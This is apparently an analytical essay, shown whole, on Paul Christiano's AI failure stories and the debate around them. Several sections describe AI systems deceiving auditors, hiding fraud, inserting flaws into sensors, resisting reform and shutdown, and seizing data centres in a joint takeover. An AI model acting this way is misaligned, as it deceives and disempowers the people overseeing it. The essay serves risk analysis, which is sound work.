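How bad the outcome is depends on which ending is right and on what one counts. The commenter who imagined great lives still thought that Part I would lose more than 99% of the future's potential value on a total view, which adds up the welfare of everyone who will ever live. Nearly all of that value lies in what people could do with the resources of the wider universe. To use invented numbers, suppose that a future in which humans settle the galaxies as they choose is worth 1,000, the best possible life for people confined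 to Earth is worth 5, and a life of poverty there is worth 1. Comfort without control then loses 995, poverty loses 999, and extinction loses 1,000, so the three are almost equally bad on the total view. For people who care mainly about themselves and their children, the difference between 5 and 0 matters most.

Christiano's measure is close to the total view. He told Filan that he thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, and that he doesn't draw a sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. He guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, which already takes into account the good chance that people succeed. If they failed as badly as possible, the loss would be close to 100%, though probably not quite as bad as a barren Earth. Wei Dai used a similar measure when he judged that, "from an astronomical waste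 perspective", a peaceful handover of the universe to AI systems would be almost as bad as a violent breakdown.

Anyone who judges outcomes this way has little need to specify whether people end up comfortable or extinct, which may be another reason Christiano left the ending so open. Most readers judge differently, and the ending could change which risks they would accept. A seventy-year-old with an illness that only advanced AI could cure might reasonably prefer a comfortable life without influence to a world that never builds such systems. The same person would have no reason to accept a plan that cured the illness and killed everyone a year later.

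## Why people could not take control back

People who are alive and fairly comfortable could still notice what was happening and correct it, so Part I needs to explain why they don't. Christiano gives only brief reasons: repairs become too complicated for humans to reason about, reform meets resistance, and states that slow down fall behind. *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (2020), by Sam Clarke, was the first sustained attempt to fill this gap. Clarke spent about 70 hours on it, mostly during a summer fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and chose Part I because he found it "more confusing and nebulous" than Part II.

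AI systems don't directly cause extinction in Part I, so Clarke reasoned that it describes an existential catastrophe only if people can never escape the bad world it leads to. Christiano hadn't made clear how likely that was, or how bad the world would be. Clarke left the severity mostly open, with possibilities ranging from humans slowly dying out, as some insects do now, to people leading fairly worthwhile lives because the proxies captured much of what they value. He thought Christiano had in mind a world somewhat better than today's, in which human values are one force among many, but he couldn't see why that was the most likely outcome.

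He says much more about likelihood, and names five things that could stop people from changing course: competition among the users of AI, lobbying by those who profit from it, real doubt about whether anything is wrong, dependence on the systems, and opposition from the systems themselves. He also looks for historical examples of these, though he calls this kind of evidence "far from decisive".

### Competition, lobbying and doubt

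Competition makes it harder to take control back, because anyone who gives up AI alone is at a disadvantage. Clarke's example is a police department that uses a biased algorithm to predict crime. A chief who sees the problem may still keep the algorithm, because hiring staff to deal with the bias would cost money and reported crime would probably rise. Competition among armies would add to this kind of pressure. Rohin Shah questioned the example in the comments because he wasn't sure that people would, on reflection, prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias. Clarke conceded that an algorithm with a crude target could sometimes be the better choice, but he worried that a habit formed with weak systems might persist once the systems were powerful.

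Lobbying protects the people who gain from the measured targets. Clarke points to the $17 million that Facebook spent lobbying the US government while regulators were trying to rein it in. In his January 2021 essay, Richard Ngo put less weight on corporate power. He thought governments could fairly easily punish even the biggest companies once politicians and the public turned against them, and he expected unprecedented harm to produce unprecedented support for stopping it. This argument doesn't depend on the misreading of Part I that Ngo later corrected.

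Ngo's expectation depends on people recognising the harm. In Part I, people are richer than before for a while. Anyone who thinks things are going well can cite rising figures, while a critic may have only a vague sense that the world isn't as good as it could be. Clarke gives the example of CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which affects officers' promotion and pay. In New York one year, reported crime was down 80%, but officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40%.

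People did eventually catch the tampering, but Clarke feared that they would find it harder to catch machine learning systems, whose workings are hard to interpret. Shah replied that these systems are much easier to inspect than human brains, so replacing officials one at a time shouldn't make matters worse. Another commenter, Ofer, answered that you can ask a newspaper editor why a story is on the front page, but it is harder to find out why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post. Clarke accepted that Part I is closer to replacing individuals than whole institutions. But he thought that institutions made of AI systems might look nothing like human ones, and that competition could favour designs that people find harder to follow.

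Clarke uses climate change as a precedent for all three pressures. A power company that stops burning fossil fuels may lose business to one that keeps burning them. Five oil companies had spent €251 million since 2010 on lobbying to weaken European climate law. Scientists didn't reach a consensus about human emissions until the 1990s, and some people still deny the problem. This is good evidence that competition, lobbying and doubt can delay a response for decades.

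The climate comparison is poor evidence that the delay would last forever. Clarke himself notes that the irreversible damage comes from physical changes to the climate, which have no equivalent in Part I. Governments that have failed to cut emissions for thirty years can still cut them next year. In another respect the comparison is too optimistic. Thermometers measure warming independently, whereas the figures that ought to reveal the damage in Part I are the ones AI systems are working to improve, so people might take even longer to agree that they have a problem.

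### Dependence and the farmers' trap

Clarke uses electricity to illustrate dependence. He expects that if researchers discovered that using it would eventually make the future worse, some people would try to modify the grid and others would try to discredit the research, but hardly anyone would give up electricity. AI could be even harder to abandon because people would stop learning the skills it replaced. Once most doctors and lawyers were AI systems, there would be little reason to pay for medical and law schools.

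Clarke's precedent is the agricultural revolution, which arguably made the average life worse for thousands of years through epidemics, hard labour and a poorer diet. Farming communities grew larger and displaced the foragers around them, so refusing to farm was dangerous. After some generations, there were too many people to feed by foraging, and farmers had probably forgotten many of the skills. The comparison shows that people can become stuck with a technology without anyone forcing them to keep it. But Clarke acknowledges some dispute about whether early farmers were worse off. If they were, the harm lasted a very long time but eventually ended as their descendants found better ways to farm.

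The main weakness in the argument from dependence is that people who can't live without AI might still be able to replace bad AI with good AI. A later critic of Clarke's argument pointed out that banning social media would be very hard, but that YouTube had already changed its recommendation algorithm, which originally maximised clicks, to learn from human feedback.

Clarke is inconsistent about whether dependence could make lock-in permanent. In his summary, he groups it with opposition as an explanation of "truly permanent lock-in". Later, when discussing opposition, he treats dependence as one more cause of delay and expense, and asks why people wouldn't eventually make a proper attempt at repair, even if it meant retraining and disruption. The later view is more convincing in most cases, since a country that had closed its medical schools could reopen them. Dependence would be much more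 serious if people also lost the ability to tell a good replacement from a bad one, because they might then keep buying new systems with the same fault. Shah gave dependence more weight than Clarke's later view does, and said that dependence and opposition captured his own reasons for expecting lock-in.

### Opposition and New Zealand

AI systems could oppose reform by hiding the need for it. If they keep health statistics, reported safety and life satisfaction high, people may never see a reason to act. Capable systems might even change what people want. They could also resist openly, because reform would usually lower their scores in the short term. More general systems could resist more strongly. Clarke imagines a limited police system that tries to minimise complaints by the end of the day. It might offer better protection to people who don't complain, but it wouldn't run a long campaign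 to persuade the public that complaining is pointless. A more general system could split a reform movement, undermine its leaders or cut funding for research into better AI. Christiano had general systems in mind, so the stronger forms of resistance are the relevant ones.

Clarke's closest historical parallel is the colonisation of New Zealand. The Māori were the only people there in 1769. British traders brought guns and metal tools, and tribes without guns suffered terribly in the wars that followed, so each tribe had good reason to trade even though the Māori as a whole lost by it. In 1848 the British bought over 30% of the country for about NZ$225,000 in today's money. Early contact was mostly peaceful and initially benefited the Māori, and about 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi. Once the settlers were established, they broke land agreements, confiscated more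 land under an 1863 law and went to war. By 1872 they had substantial influence over the country's future. Shah thought this was quite close to how he would expect AI failure to happen.

The case shows how a people can lose control through a series of trades that each made sense at the time, and that early benefits are weak evidence of good intentions later. But the British arrived as a separate people with their own aims, backed by an empire. AI systems begin as products that people train, own and can switch off, so the story still has to explain how they become similarly independent. The Māori loss was also not completely irreversible. New Zealand set up a tribunal in 1975 to hear Māori claims, and governments have since returned some land and paid compensation. They did so largely because the settlers' descendants came to think they owed it, and there is no guarantee that AI systems would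 ever feel a similar obligation.

Ngo also saw no good reason why millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals would push in the same direction, when their effects might mostly cancel out. A system that maximises a retailer's profits has little reason to defend a police system from reform, and might even benefit from the reform if crime hurts sales. Reformers who changed one industry at a time might therefore face resistance only from that industry's systems. A sweeping reform would threaten all the systems at once, giving them a common interest in stopping it even if their goals otherwise differed. If so, gradual reform is safer, though slower, than a sudden attempt to take everything back.

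### Using better AI to replace bad AI

In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Carl Shulman doubted that the world could stay in the half-controlled state of Part I for long. He argued that people with fairly well aligned AI would immediately use it to build better aligned AI, and would largely undo harms such as Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If they had already lost the power to undo things, he argued, they would go on to lose nearly all control over the future. He could imagine one lasting mixture, in which AI systems took over the United States and China, including their robot armies, while Japan's systems stayed under human control and both kinds of country survived.

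Shulman's argument depends on how AI systems' flaws affect their ability to help people remove flaws. As an invented example, suppose each generation of AI helps people remove 20% of the flaws in the previous one, while its new abilities add ten more. The number of flaws then settles at fifty, whatever it was at the start, so a halfway state is stable. The world moves towards one extreme or the other only if badly flawed systems are much worse at removing flaws.

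That is plausible, and a reply from the commenter SoerenMind suggests why. Somewhat aligned systems may aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. The most plausible way around this is for the systems to produce solutions that people can check, but if people could check them, supervising AI would have been relatively easy anyway. SoerenMind also considered whether people and a somewhat aligned system could build a slightly smarter and better aligned one, and so on. This would work if the partnership kept getting more capable as alignment improved, which SoerenMind thought likely but called "a big assumption". Christiano didn't reply to Shulman's argument there.

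Christiano did answer a similar question in January 2021, when the commenter who doubted that the whimper would lead to catastrophe asked why people couldn't keep working on alignment and replace the bad systems with better ones. He replied that they could keep working on it and keep failing, because the problem might be very hard or even impossible, or the effort might be poor. He thought that if the world were already spending a billion dollars a year on alignment, much of it might go to irrelevant work while real progress stayed slow.

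His most important reason was speed. He found it quite plausible that massive investment wouldn't begin until five or ten years before the singularity. If a solution needed fifteen years of work, starting ten years before would be too late. Clarke had been less certain about the effect of speed, because a problem that develops quickly is more likely to alarm people into acting together. He still leaned towards thinking faster progress was worse, since institutions move slowly even when alarmed.

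Speed makes the delays much more dangerous, but a late solution is useless only if something prevents people from applying it. A cure that arrives five years late still helps everyone who is ill by then. Christiano answered that people may fail when they finally try to replace the deployed systems. The commenter had already guessed that the systems might not allow it because it would interfere with their continued operation, an explanation that again depends on the systems opposing people.

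### What economics can and can't support

Economists have studied a milder version of the same problem for decades. A principal hires an agent to do a job, but the agent may have different interests and be hard to monitor. An agency rent is whatever the agent gets above the minimum needed to secure the work. For example, a builder who would repair a roof for £1,000 might charge £1,200 because the owner can't tell how long the repair takes.

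The economist Robin Hanson said in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019) that Christiano's fear didn't fit the large literature on agency failures. He took Christiano to mean that more capable AI systems would extract such huge rents that people would end up far worse off than before.

Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, asked Christiano whether he meant that AI systems would extract unusually large agency rents. He said no and compared AI to a rising China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless there is a conflict. Ordinary rents would be enough for his story, because they would let AI systems accumulate wealth and influence. The main loss would come later, when the systems used that influence to shape the future or fight over it. Carlier and Davidson compare this to an employee who uses her wages to buy a gun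 and shoots her employer, which certainly leaves the employer worse off but isn't an agency rent.

Modest rents could add up. In an invented example, if AI systems held 1% of the world's wealth and it grew by 30% a year while everyone else's grew by 3%, they would hold half of the total in about twenty years. This assumes that they can keep and reinvest what they earn. Carlier and Davidson note that some systems will be switched off after each use, which would limit their ability to accumulate wealth. Hanson and Christiano both thought that AI's owners could take most of the wealth it produced, leaving the systems only the rents.

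Carlier and Davidson concluded that existing economics provides little evidence for or against Christiano's story. Rents tend to be larger when tasks are complex and hard to monitor, and smaller when agents compete, which AI systems might do fiercely because they are easy to copy. New models could help estimate how these effects balance, but existing ones rarely have a principal who is less capable than the agent. An extensive search found only two papers in which the principal is less rational than the agent. Small changes in a model's assumptions can also change its results. Carlier and Davidson originally wrote that agents would inevitably extract some rents, but weakened the claim after Wei Dai pointed to a textbook-style model with imperfect monitoring and no rents.

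*Multi-agent systems should be treated as principal-agent problems* (2026) applies the framework to systems that people already use. It argues that agents built on language models are costly to monitor and may have goals that differ from their principals', and it cites evidence that such agents sometimes disclose information selectively or deceive their overseers. This makes it more plausible that AI agents will fail to serve their principals' interests, but it doesn't show that people would be unable to dismiss them.

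Economists usually assume in their models that a court will enforce a contract, so the models can't show whether people could enforce contracts with AI systems. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, made this objection to Hanson. Carlier and Davidson replied that if people couldn't enforce such contracts, they would quickly realise and stop using the systems. One commenter thought this reply assumed part of what was in dispute, because people might not find out by trial and error in time, or might accept small losses in return for larger benefits.

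### From a long delay to a permanent loss

A permanent loss of control would have to survive the things that have ended past regimes, which *AGI and lock-in* lists as foreign intervention, ageing and death, internal rebellion, and technological or social changes that favour new values. These could also weaken the competition, lobbying and doubt that keep people from taking control back. An executive who has captured a regulator will eventually retire or die, and another country may show that a different policy works better. AI systems don't age, and they could copy themselves, so a world run by them might not have the same weaknesses.

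The critic who brought up YouTube went through Clarke's list and argued that nothing on it would make a catastrophe from misaligned AI permanent unless the systems sought power. Coordination is hard today, but the critic saw no obvious reason for it to be much harder in several hundred years. Christiano largely agreed. A commenter on *What failure looks like* quotes his later view: "I think misaligned power-seeking is the main way the problem is locked in."

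A deceptive system could hide the damage it does because that keeps its score up, without resisting an order to shut down. But a single reliable measurement could expose the damage, and people could then turn the system off. To stay hidden for centuries, the system would have to stop anyone from taking such a measurement, which would mean exercising a great deal of power over people.

Most of Clarke's post therefore explains why people would respond late. His claim that the loss of control would be permanent depends on his short account of AI systems opposing reform. AI systems could oppose reform without the hidden goals described in Part II. A system whose only goal is to keep reported crime low has a reason to stop people from changing that goal, because a system with a different goal would let reported crime rise. A badly chosen proxy could then produce an AI that seeks power, provided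 that the AI can plan far enough ahead and its goal extends to its score beyond its current task.

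## The April 2021 story, stage by stage

Christiano built his April 2021 story, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, around systems like these, which plan far ahead to protect a score. He had written it a few months earlier and posted it after Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, published a similar story. In Christiano's story, none of the AI systems has a hidden goal of the kind described in Part II, and people respond sensibly to most of what goes wrong.

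### A boom that people judge by its results

At the start, machine learning runs factories, warehouses, shipping and construction. AI systems design factory robots, invest in companies based on AI-generated audits, and help the Pentagon decide which drones to buy. They also design and test new AI systems, and robots build the data centres where those systems are trained. Investors can't tell whether they are in a bubble, but they can see huge solar farms going up and don't want to miss out. American defence officials have no idea what a war would now look like. They mainly want to keep the boom going as fast in the US as in China, because falling even a few years behind might make the country irrelevant.

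So far people more or less understand what is happening, but soon they can no longer judge the work itself. An engineer can't look at a factory design and tell whether it gives up too much robustness to save money. An investor can't assess an argument that depends on how the whole economy, including the price of electricity, will change over the next six months. People therefore judge by results. They know that Amazon pays its shareholders, that American cities survive in elaborate war games, and that their own account balances go up.

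This is a better reason for training on results than the one Christiano gave in Part I, which was mostly that machine learning happens to work that way. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk that retells the mechanism, Christiano (2023) compares training on results to selecting an organism. A breeder judges an animal by how well it does, without studying how it makes its decisions. People who don't understand a field have little choice but to let the AI act and see what happens, whatever kind of AI it is.

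The first failures follow quickly. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with the auditors who value its output, and reports an excellent quarter despite having no revenue. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as they can corrupt the communications coming out of it, so that everything looks fine. Each system produces a result that only looks good. Current AI systems often seem to do this on difficult tasks, according to Redwood Research's 2026 post *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*.

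### One client, one adviser and a Ponzi scheme

A Ponzi scheme pays earlier investors with money from later ones, so account statements show excellent returns until too many people ask for their money back. Christiano describes the adviser's part in a few sentences, but some invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism.

Suppose a client gives £100,000 to an AI adviser whose developers trained it to raise the balance on her year-end statement. An honest fund would add £8,000, but a Ponzi scheme would report a gain of £30,000, so the adviser chooses the scheme. It may understand that the scheme will collapse and that the client will be furious, but its training gave it no reason to care. This makes it misaligned by Christiano's definition, unlike the assistant who bought apples by mistake. The client finds out when she tries to withdraw her money and can't. Regulators eventually shut the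 fund, but people with bad advisers still lose a lot.

"It's not hard to fix these problems," Christiano writes. The developers also start scoring the adviser on what people learn later. If a fraud comes to light, the adviser gets no credit for the apparent gain and is scored as if it had lost, say, £100,000. It can learn the general idea of fraud from the many past cases, so it doesn't need a list of banned funds. If the scheme has a 60% chance of discovery, its expected score is now 40% of £30,000 minus 60% of £100,000, or −£48,000, so the honest fund scores far higher.

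The new target is much closer to what the client wants, but it still differs. She wants money she can spend, while the adviser is scored on reaching a high balance that nobody will later recognise as fraudulent. Suppose it finds a more elaborate fraud with the same apparent gain but a 5% chance of discovery. The expected score is 95% of £30,000 minus 5% of £100,000, or £23,500, which beats the honest fund. With these numbers, fraud scores higher than the honest fund whenever the chance of discovery is below about 17%. A penalty of £1 million would lower that threshold to about 2%, but no penalty would lower the expected score of a fraud that will never be discovered.

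The penalty also gives the adviser a reason to hide things. If it could turn the first fraud into the second by tampering with an auditor's records, it would do better than it would with the honest fund, as long as the tampering cost less than £15,500. Before the penalty, it had no reason to tamper with the records.

Penalizing a system for bad behavior may teach it to avoid the behavior or to hide it. In the 2023 talk, Christiano imagined a system that gets a low score for ruining a server. The system might learn to stop doing such things, or it might learn to make sure no human ever gives them a low score. Either lesson would have avoided the penalty, and he found it "very unclear" which one training would produce. He put the chance of bad outcomes like this in the tens of percent and didn't call them very likely. In the April story he assumes the bad case, in which the systems care about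 how things will look to people later and not about how they really are.

### The training method

The story's systems learn in roughly the way Christiano calls the "unaligned benchmark". In 2018 he described this method as a standard for alignment researchers to compete with, because it might produce very capable AI that isn't safe. The further a safe method falls short of it, the more pressure everyone will feel to abandon safety and accept the risk.

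Developers using this method train three parts together. The first is a predictive model, which learns what the AI will observe after each action. The second is a reward model, which learns to predict the scores people give to sequences of actions and predicted observations. The third proposes actions and estimates how well they will turn out. It improves by searching many steps ahead, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero does in chess.

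In the adviser's case, the search would run through a very large number of possible investments. For each one, the predictive model would forecast the resulting bank statements, audits and news reports, and the reward model would estimate how a person would rate them. The adviser would then make the investment with the highest estimate. An accurate reward model would give a high rating to a fraud that would fool everyone, because people would rate it highly.

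Christiano considered two ways of asking people for better ratings and thought neither would work. People could rate whether they are still in control, but they can only tell whether they seem to be, so an AI could get high ratings by taking control while people still appeared to have it. Or people could rate how good the outcome is, but they would have to judge an entire future world from what appears on a screen.

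An AI can therefore learn its training target correctly and still cause a disaster. In the maze example, the system would head for doors of any colour, as it was trained to, even though its developers wanted it to find the way out. In the comments on the story, Christiano stressed that every machine in it is individually misaligned, so the disaster doesn't come from aligned systems interfering with one another. Each machine looks for plans that people will approve of in hindsight, and all of them find such plans.

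He had also seen in 2018 that better checks might eventually lead developers to train a system that can control what it observes only by physically overpowering people, which is roughly how the April story ends. If developers can't repair the reward model, they may instead keep making it harder for the AI to tamper with its own observations, and each improvement rules out some of the easier kinds of tampering.

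### More cameras and less understanding

People in the story check their machines extensively. They audit the auditors, and they train AI systems to predict the readings of so many sensors that anything odd ought to show up. If someone threatens an auditor, the office cameras or email records will reveal it, and if someone corrupts the link to one camera, a hundred others can record it.

Meanwhile the economy becomes harder to follow. Automated factories mostly make parts for other automated factories, often in places where few people used to live. Academics study the machines that AI has designed and no longer contribute much. Chief executives mainly decide how to delegate to AI, and they can sound as if they understand their companies only because AI assistants write their talking points. The officers in charge of the automated army don't understand it either.

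At this stage people could still shut everything down, or leave the new factories idle while experts worked out what was going on. But a country that did either alone would be accepting "military irrelevance", and its AI systems can show it good forecasts of what would happen if China carried on. Life is also getting better, with beautiful new homes and excellent products, and nobody can say exactly what the harm is. Many people are still frightened, and Christiano compares them to passengers on a train that is going too fast to jump off.

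Drones provide the clearest example of a competent response. They eventually become able to do serious harm that nobody can trace to a legal person, and a city without automated defences would be open to theft, kidnapping and extortion. Governments act before it gets that bad. They bring in more cameras, complicated bookkeeping and, in time, a complete inventory of everyone who could build a lethal drone. Somebody is now liable for any damage, so every AI system in the world in effect has a penalty for harming people. This extends the adviser's penalty to a whole economy, and it works. But other AI systems built and maintain these controls, and people's only evidence that the controls work is that they are safe, just as their evidence that the treaties between states more or less work is that nobody is dying.

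Richard Ngo had argued against Part I that unprecedented harm would lead to unprecedented support for stopping it. Christiano accepts most of that argument in this story. Scandals lead to successful reforms, and governments deal with the drones before the worst happens. But governments strongly prefer measures that don't make their countries less competitive, so nothing slows the machines down enough for people to catch up. Repeated success also makes it reasonable to hand more of the checking to AI, since each new layer of AI oversight has a good record behind it.

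### Warnings nobody can check

For a while, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular development might cause trouble one day, and people act on the warnings. Then the explanations become too complicated to follow. When people investigate a complaint, some AI auditors tell them there is no problem, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in a way people would understand. People who take a factory apart find huge numbers of incomprehensible robots, and can trace a component along the supply chain without learning what it is for. They have to ask another AI whether the factory is making widgets or weapons.

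A warning is useful only if it is more likely when there is real danger. Suppose a sceptical auditor raises the alarm at 99 out of 100 dangerous factories and at 99 out of 100 safe ones. It misses almost no dangerous factories, but the owner can't learn from its alarm whether a factory is dangerous. An auditor that passes every factory is just as useless. Hiring more auditors with the same training doesn't help, and people become numb to the warnings.

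The machinery for detecting problems eventually breaks down completely, without leaving a trace in any report. Vulnerabilities are inserted into the sensors' software, communications are disrupted, and machines destroy other sensors too quickly for anyone to notice. Data centres are seized, and "images of optimal news forever" replace the data used for training. People who might intervene are stopped or killed, and everything is now perfect from the machines' point of view.

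People had been able to prevent every earlier attempt to seize power because their forecasts would have shown a visible catastrophe. Their checks couldn't stop a seizure that wouldn't show up. Christiano later explained in the comments that the machines building and defending the sensor networks had deliberately put weaknesses in them for attackers who would avoid any appearance of trouble.

Experts aren't very surprised by the result. They could have used the existing sensors to design new ones, but the new ones would still have had to improve some figure people could already measure. Only human insight could extend what people could measure, by anticipating a new kind of problem or telling a true warning from a false one. That had always been slow, and by the end it was hopelessly slow compared with the automated economy.

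Christiano doesn't explain in the story why the machines act when they do, but he offered an explanation in the 2023 talk. He argued that an AI that misbehaves alone will fail because other AI systems will oppose or report it, but that if nearly all of them join in, they will succeed. Each system's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do, as in a human coup. Christiano suggested, as he had in Part II, that a war could trigger a joint takeover. A few systems might also start behaving strangely, which would persuade others that humans were losing control and that it was time to seize their own rewards. The easier a joint takeover would be, the fewer systems it would take to start one. Ngo had wanted this kind of account of the cascade in Part II, and it would fit the April story too.

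### What Christiano assumed

Christiano didn't present the story as his main forecast. In it, alignment is somewhat harder than he expected, society handles AI more competently than he expected, and the outcome is still worse than he expected. Inner alignment also turns out to be "a surprisingly small problem". He guessed that the story was at about the 10th to 20th percentile on each of these axes.

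If the first three were independent, and each had a 10% to 20% chance of being at least this far from his expectations, the chance of all three together would be between 0.1% and 0.8%. They aren't independent, since a harder alignment problem makes a bad outcome more likely and a competent society makes it less likely. The calculation is therefore only a rough guide to how much less likely Christiano made the story in order to keep it clear. Assuming an unusually competent society is still useful, because readers then can't blame the disaster on stupidity.

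In the comments, he said the story's outcome is worse than he expected mainly because the people in it make so little progress. He thought people in the future would have a long subjective time to work on these problems and would get much further.

Christiano centred the story on a world that takes about three years to get from "kind of weird" to the singularity, which felt a bit fast to him. His own guess was between 3 and 30 years, depending largely on where one draws the line for "kind of weird", but also on what is technically possible and on regulation, including whether competition between the US and China leads to very fast adoption. He thought a much faster takeoff would make the story much scarier, and that a slower one would make it much less scary because people would have time to solve the problems.

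The difference between three and thirty years matters a lot in a story about institutions that can't keep up. An American president elected near the start of a three-year period could still be in the same term at the end. In thirty years, a country could train a generation of engineers to study the new factories, change governments several times, and try a number of treaties. Christiano's claim that human insight is hopelessly slow is convincing if the story takes three years, but much less so if it takes thirty.

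### How the story could vary

Christiano also changed the goals that the systems learn. In one variation, an AI's goal is a low loss, meaning a good score in training, and it identifies with one copy of itself. It cares only about the data going into that copy, so it needs to seize only the hardware that copy runs on and can leave the world's other sensors alone. In another, the AI is an influence-seeking system like those in Part II. It only has to stop people from taking back the resources it controls, and doesn't have to fool any cameras.

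He thought that both variations would usually fail somewhat earlier than the main story and leave more technical ways out, but that adding or strengthening sensors would help much less. He expected some researchers, for example at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, to find his main version extremely implausible because its systems really do care about what the sensors show. He chose it partly because he was particularly interested in outer alignment, and partly because the same failures help to make treachery possible. He thought that people who understood events well enough to survive this story could also catch most treacherous systems.

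The details of the training method matter less to him, and he expected the basic story to hold if AI systems relied more on planning or deduction, or even if they involved almost no learning. The story does require AI that can apply what it learns to long-term plans well enough that nobody can compete without it. Ngo had doubted this because developers can't run millions of year-long trials. The Ponzi example partly answers him, because a penalty for frauds discovered a year later trains the adviser to think a year ahead. It doesn't show that developers would have enough such cases, or that the adviser would learn to think ten years ahead.

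Christiano doubted that a real society would be as competent and unified as the one he describes. He thought there was probably a whole family of stories in which everything is a mess much earlier. In these stories, people yell at each other, AI systems commit widespread fraud and theft, and the mechanisms for correcting problems break down as civilisation collapses. He thought that version was worth working out in detail but didn't attempt it.

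The last variation concerns alignment research. The story hardly mentions it, even though Christiano expected a huge amount of it at that point, much of it done by powerful AI assistants. He thought there was a reasonable chance that alignment isn't very tractable, in which case the research might change little. Much would depend on how well people could use AI to help and on whether they would recognise good ideas and act on them. This is a large omission, because the earlier dispute about whether people could use better AI to replace bad AI depended on this research, and here Christiano assumes that it fails.

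### How concrete the story is

Most of the new detail concerns who acts and by what steps. In Part I the actors were "corporations" and "law enforcement", while here they include an investment adviser, a factory, its auditors and the systems that guard the cameras. A regulator could use this list to work out whom to inspect. Christiano also explains why each stage leads to the next, at least until people can no longer judge warnings. The story is less specific about both actors and steps at the seizure, which he describes largely in the passive voice: vulnerabilities "are inserted" and data centres "are seized". He identified some of the responsible machines only in the comments, and the text gives no trigger for the seizure.

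The story has a clear sequence and takes about three years, but Christiano gives no starting date and doesn't say how long any stage lasts.

Christiano explains irreversibility much better here than in Part I. Once the machines hold the data centres and can kill anyone who interferes, they have both a reason and the means to keep their scores high forever. Before that, competition is the only obstacle to stopping, and it only prevents stopping unilaterally. The US and China could have stopped together while people still understood the system well enough to shut it down. The point of no return must come between the loss of that understanding and the seizure of the data centres, but Christiano doesn't say where.

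People end up "either dead or totally disempowered", and the story doesn't specify which. In the comments, Christiano thought the machines would most likely kill people incidentally while seizing the sensors, or else use a tiny fraction of their resources to keep people alive and happy but powerless. In the story, the machines clearly take control by force. It is therefore a gradual failure story for most of its length but ends with a takeover, which Christiano had left out of Part I.

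## What the 2021 stories still left unspecified

LessWrong's moderators recommended the April 2021 story, and one of them called it "perhaps the most detailed yet informative story" of AI failure they had read. The moderator compared it with the stories of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about advanced AI. In his stories, takeoff is 10 to 1,000 times faster, and people wake up one day and then everyone dies, which leaves little to describe. The moderator thought the slower story made it easier to see how things go wrong, and wanted others to write stories with different assumptions.

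One reader thought Christiano's story would read about the same with "complex financial product" in place of "AI". Before the crash of 2007–2008, banks sold products that depended on other products. Even specialists admitted that they didn't fully understand them, but few people cared while the products made money. This supports Christiano's account of the boom, since people have carried on with something profitable that they couldn't follow. But mortgage bonds didn't resist government intervention as the machines in the story do, and readers mostly wanted to know why nothing stops the machines or goes wrong sooner.

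### Why no inspector raises the alarm

In the story, some AIs check other AIs, so one reader asked why a security AI couldn't earn a large reward by exposing the plan to seize the cameras. A flawless worldwide seizure would take a huge effort, and a single informer could ruin it. The reader knew the story's answer, that people can't understand the evidence these AIs find, but wanted to know why they can't.

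Christiano agreed that evidence people could understand would be enough, because people would train some AI systems to explain risks to them. The plans therefore must not look clearly bad to people "even when all the potential gotchas are pointed out". They might involve tiny machines that behave in complicated ways, or computer systems whose interactions nobody can work out. Testing such a plan by experiment might cost far too much without an insight that only AI systems can reach. AI systems might also build new ones that people know only through predictions of their behavior.

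In his later talk, Christiano gave more ordinary reasons why people might lose track. AI systems will have seen far more data about their fields than any person has, and a great many of them will be thinking very quickly. Today, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand the field it will work in, but they are likely to automate that job too.

These are good reasons to expect that people won't understand a factory's design. They don't explain the seizure as well, because it includes simple acts such as hacking and smashing cameras. Suppose an inspector finds a flaw that lets an outsider replace a camera's picture. The inspector could ask someone to stand in front of the camera, then show an empty room on the screen. Anyone would understand that demonstration without knowing how the software works. Christiano's answer therefore works only if the preparations stay incomprehensible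 until it is too late for a demonstration to help, or if the inspectors have some reason not to give one. Inspectors trained to prevent reports of trouble would have such a reason, but the reader was asking about inspectors rewarded for finding trouble.

Christiano said the incomprehensible plans were one of the main ways the story was "more pessimistic than my default". He added that his other assumptions might rule out the most plausible failures, especially that takeoff lasts several years, that society is reasonably competent, and that AI systems learn their training target correctly. He still expected events to become incomprehensible eventually, but he thought AI would more likely have time to solve alignment first, or to help people move to "a new world order".

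Other readers doubted that things would get so hard to follow. One pointed out that a car is still a box with wheels and an engine, so an AI would struggle to hide a machine gun in the steering wheel, especially if independent suppliers made the parts. Another replied that a gun would add weight and cost without improving the AI's score. This reader thought an AI was far more likely to remove metal that no crash test requires, and people would then die in crashes they would have survived in a more cautiously designed car. Engineers could add the missing test within a week. Christiano wrote that reports about results are one kind of understanding, but he was afraid of relying on them and on such repairs, because efforts to reduce near misses may just turn them into full catastrophes.

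### No war and no peace treaty

Christiano's story contains war games but no war. One reader found this surprising, because rapid technological change can give one side an advantage, or make it think it has one. A country that learned to shoot down nuclear missiles, for example, might take risks that it wouldn't take today. Christiano answered that he had mostly followed the recent trend of about seventy years without a major war. He allowed that one might break out before the changes sped up, and noted that the takeoff in his story feels shorter than seventy years to the people living through it.

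That answer is reasonable if the risk of war stays about the same. With a 1% chance of a major war each year, the chance of at least one during a three-year takeoff is about 3%. If the upheaval raised the yearly chance to 10%, the three-year chance would be about 27%, and the assumption of peace would need defending. Christiano didn't say whether he expected the risk to rise.

The same reader asked why the AI systems all seemed to be on one side. Christiano said they weren't, and imagined them constantly competing in ordinary ways, for example as rival marketing systems for McDonald's and Burger King. But he thought that if many of them do better when people are deluded, they will all tend to push toward deluding people. He had no strong view on whether they would explicitly agree to do this. He also assumed that some developers would release AI systems that didn't try to look good to people,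 but thought these would add only a minority of the competitive pressure.

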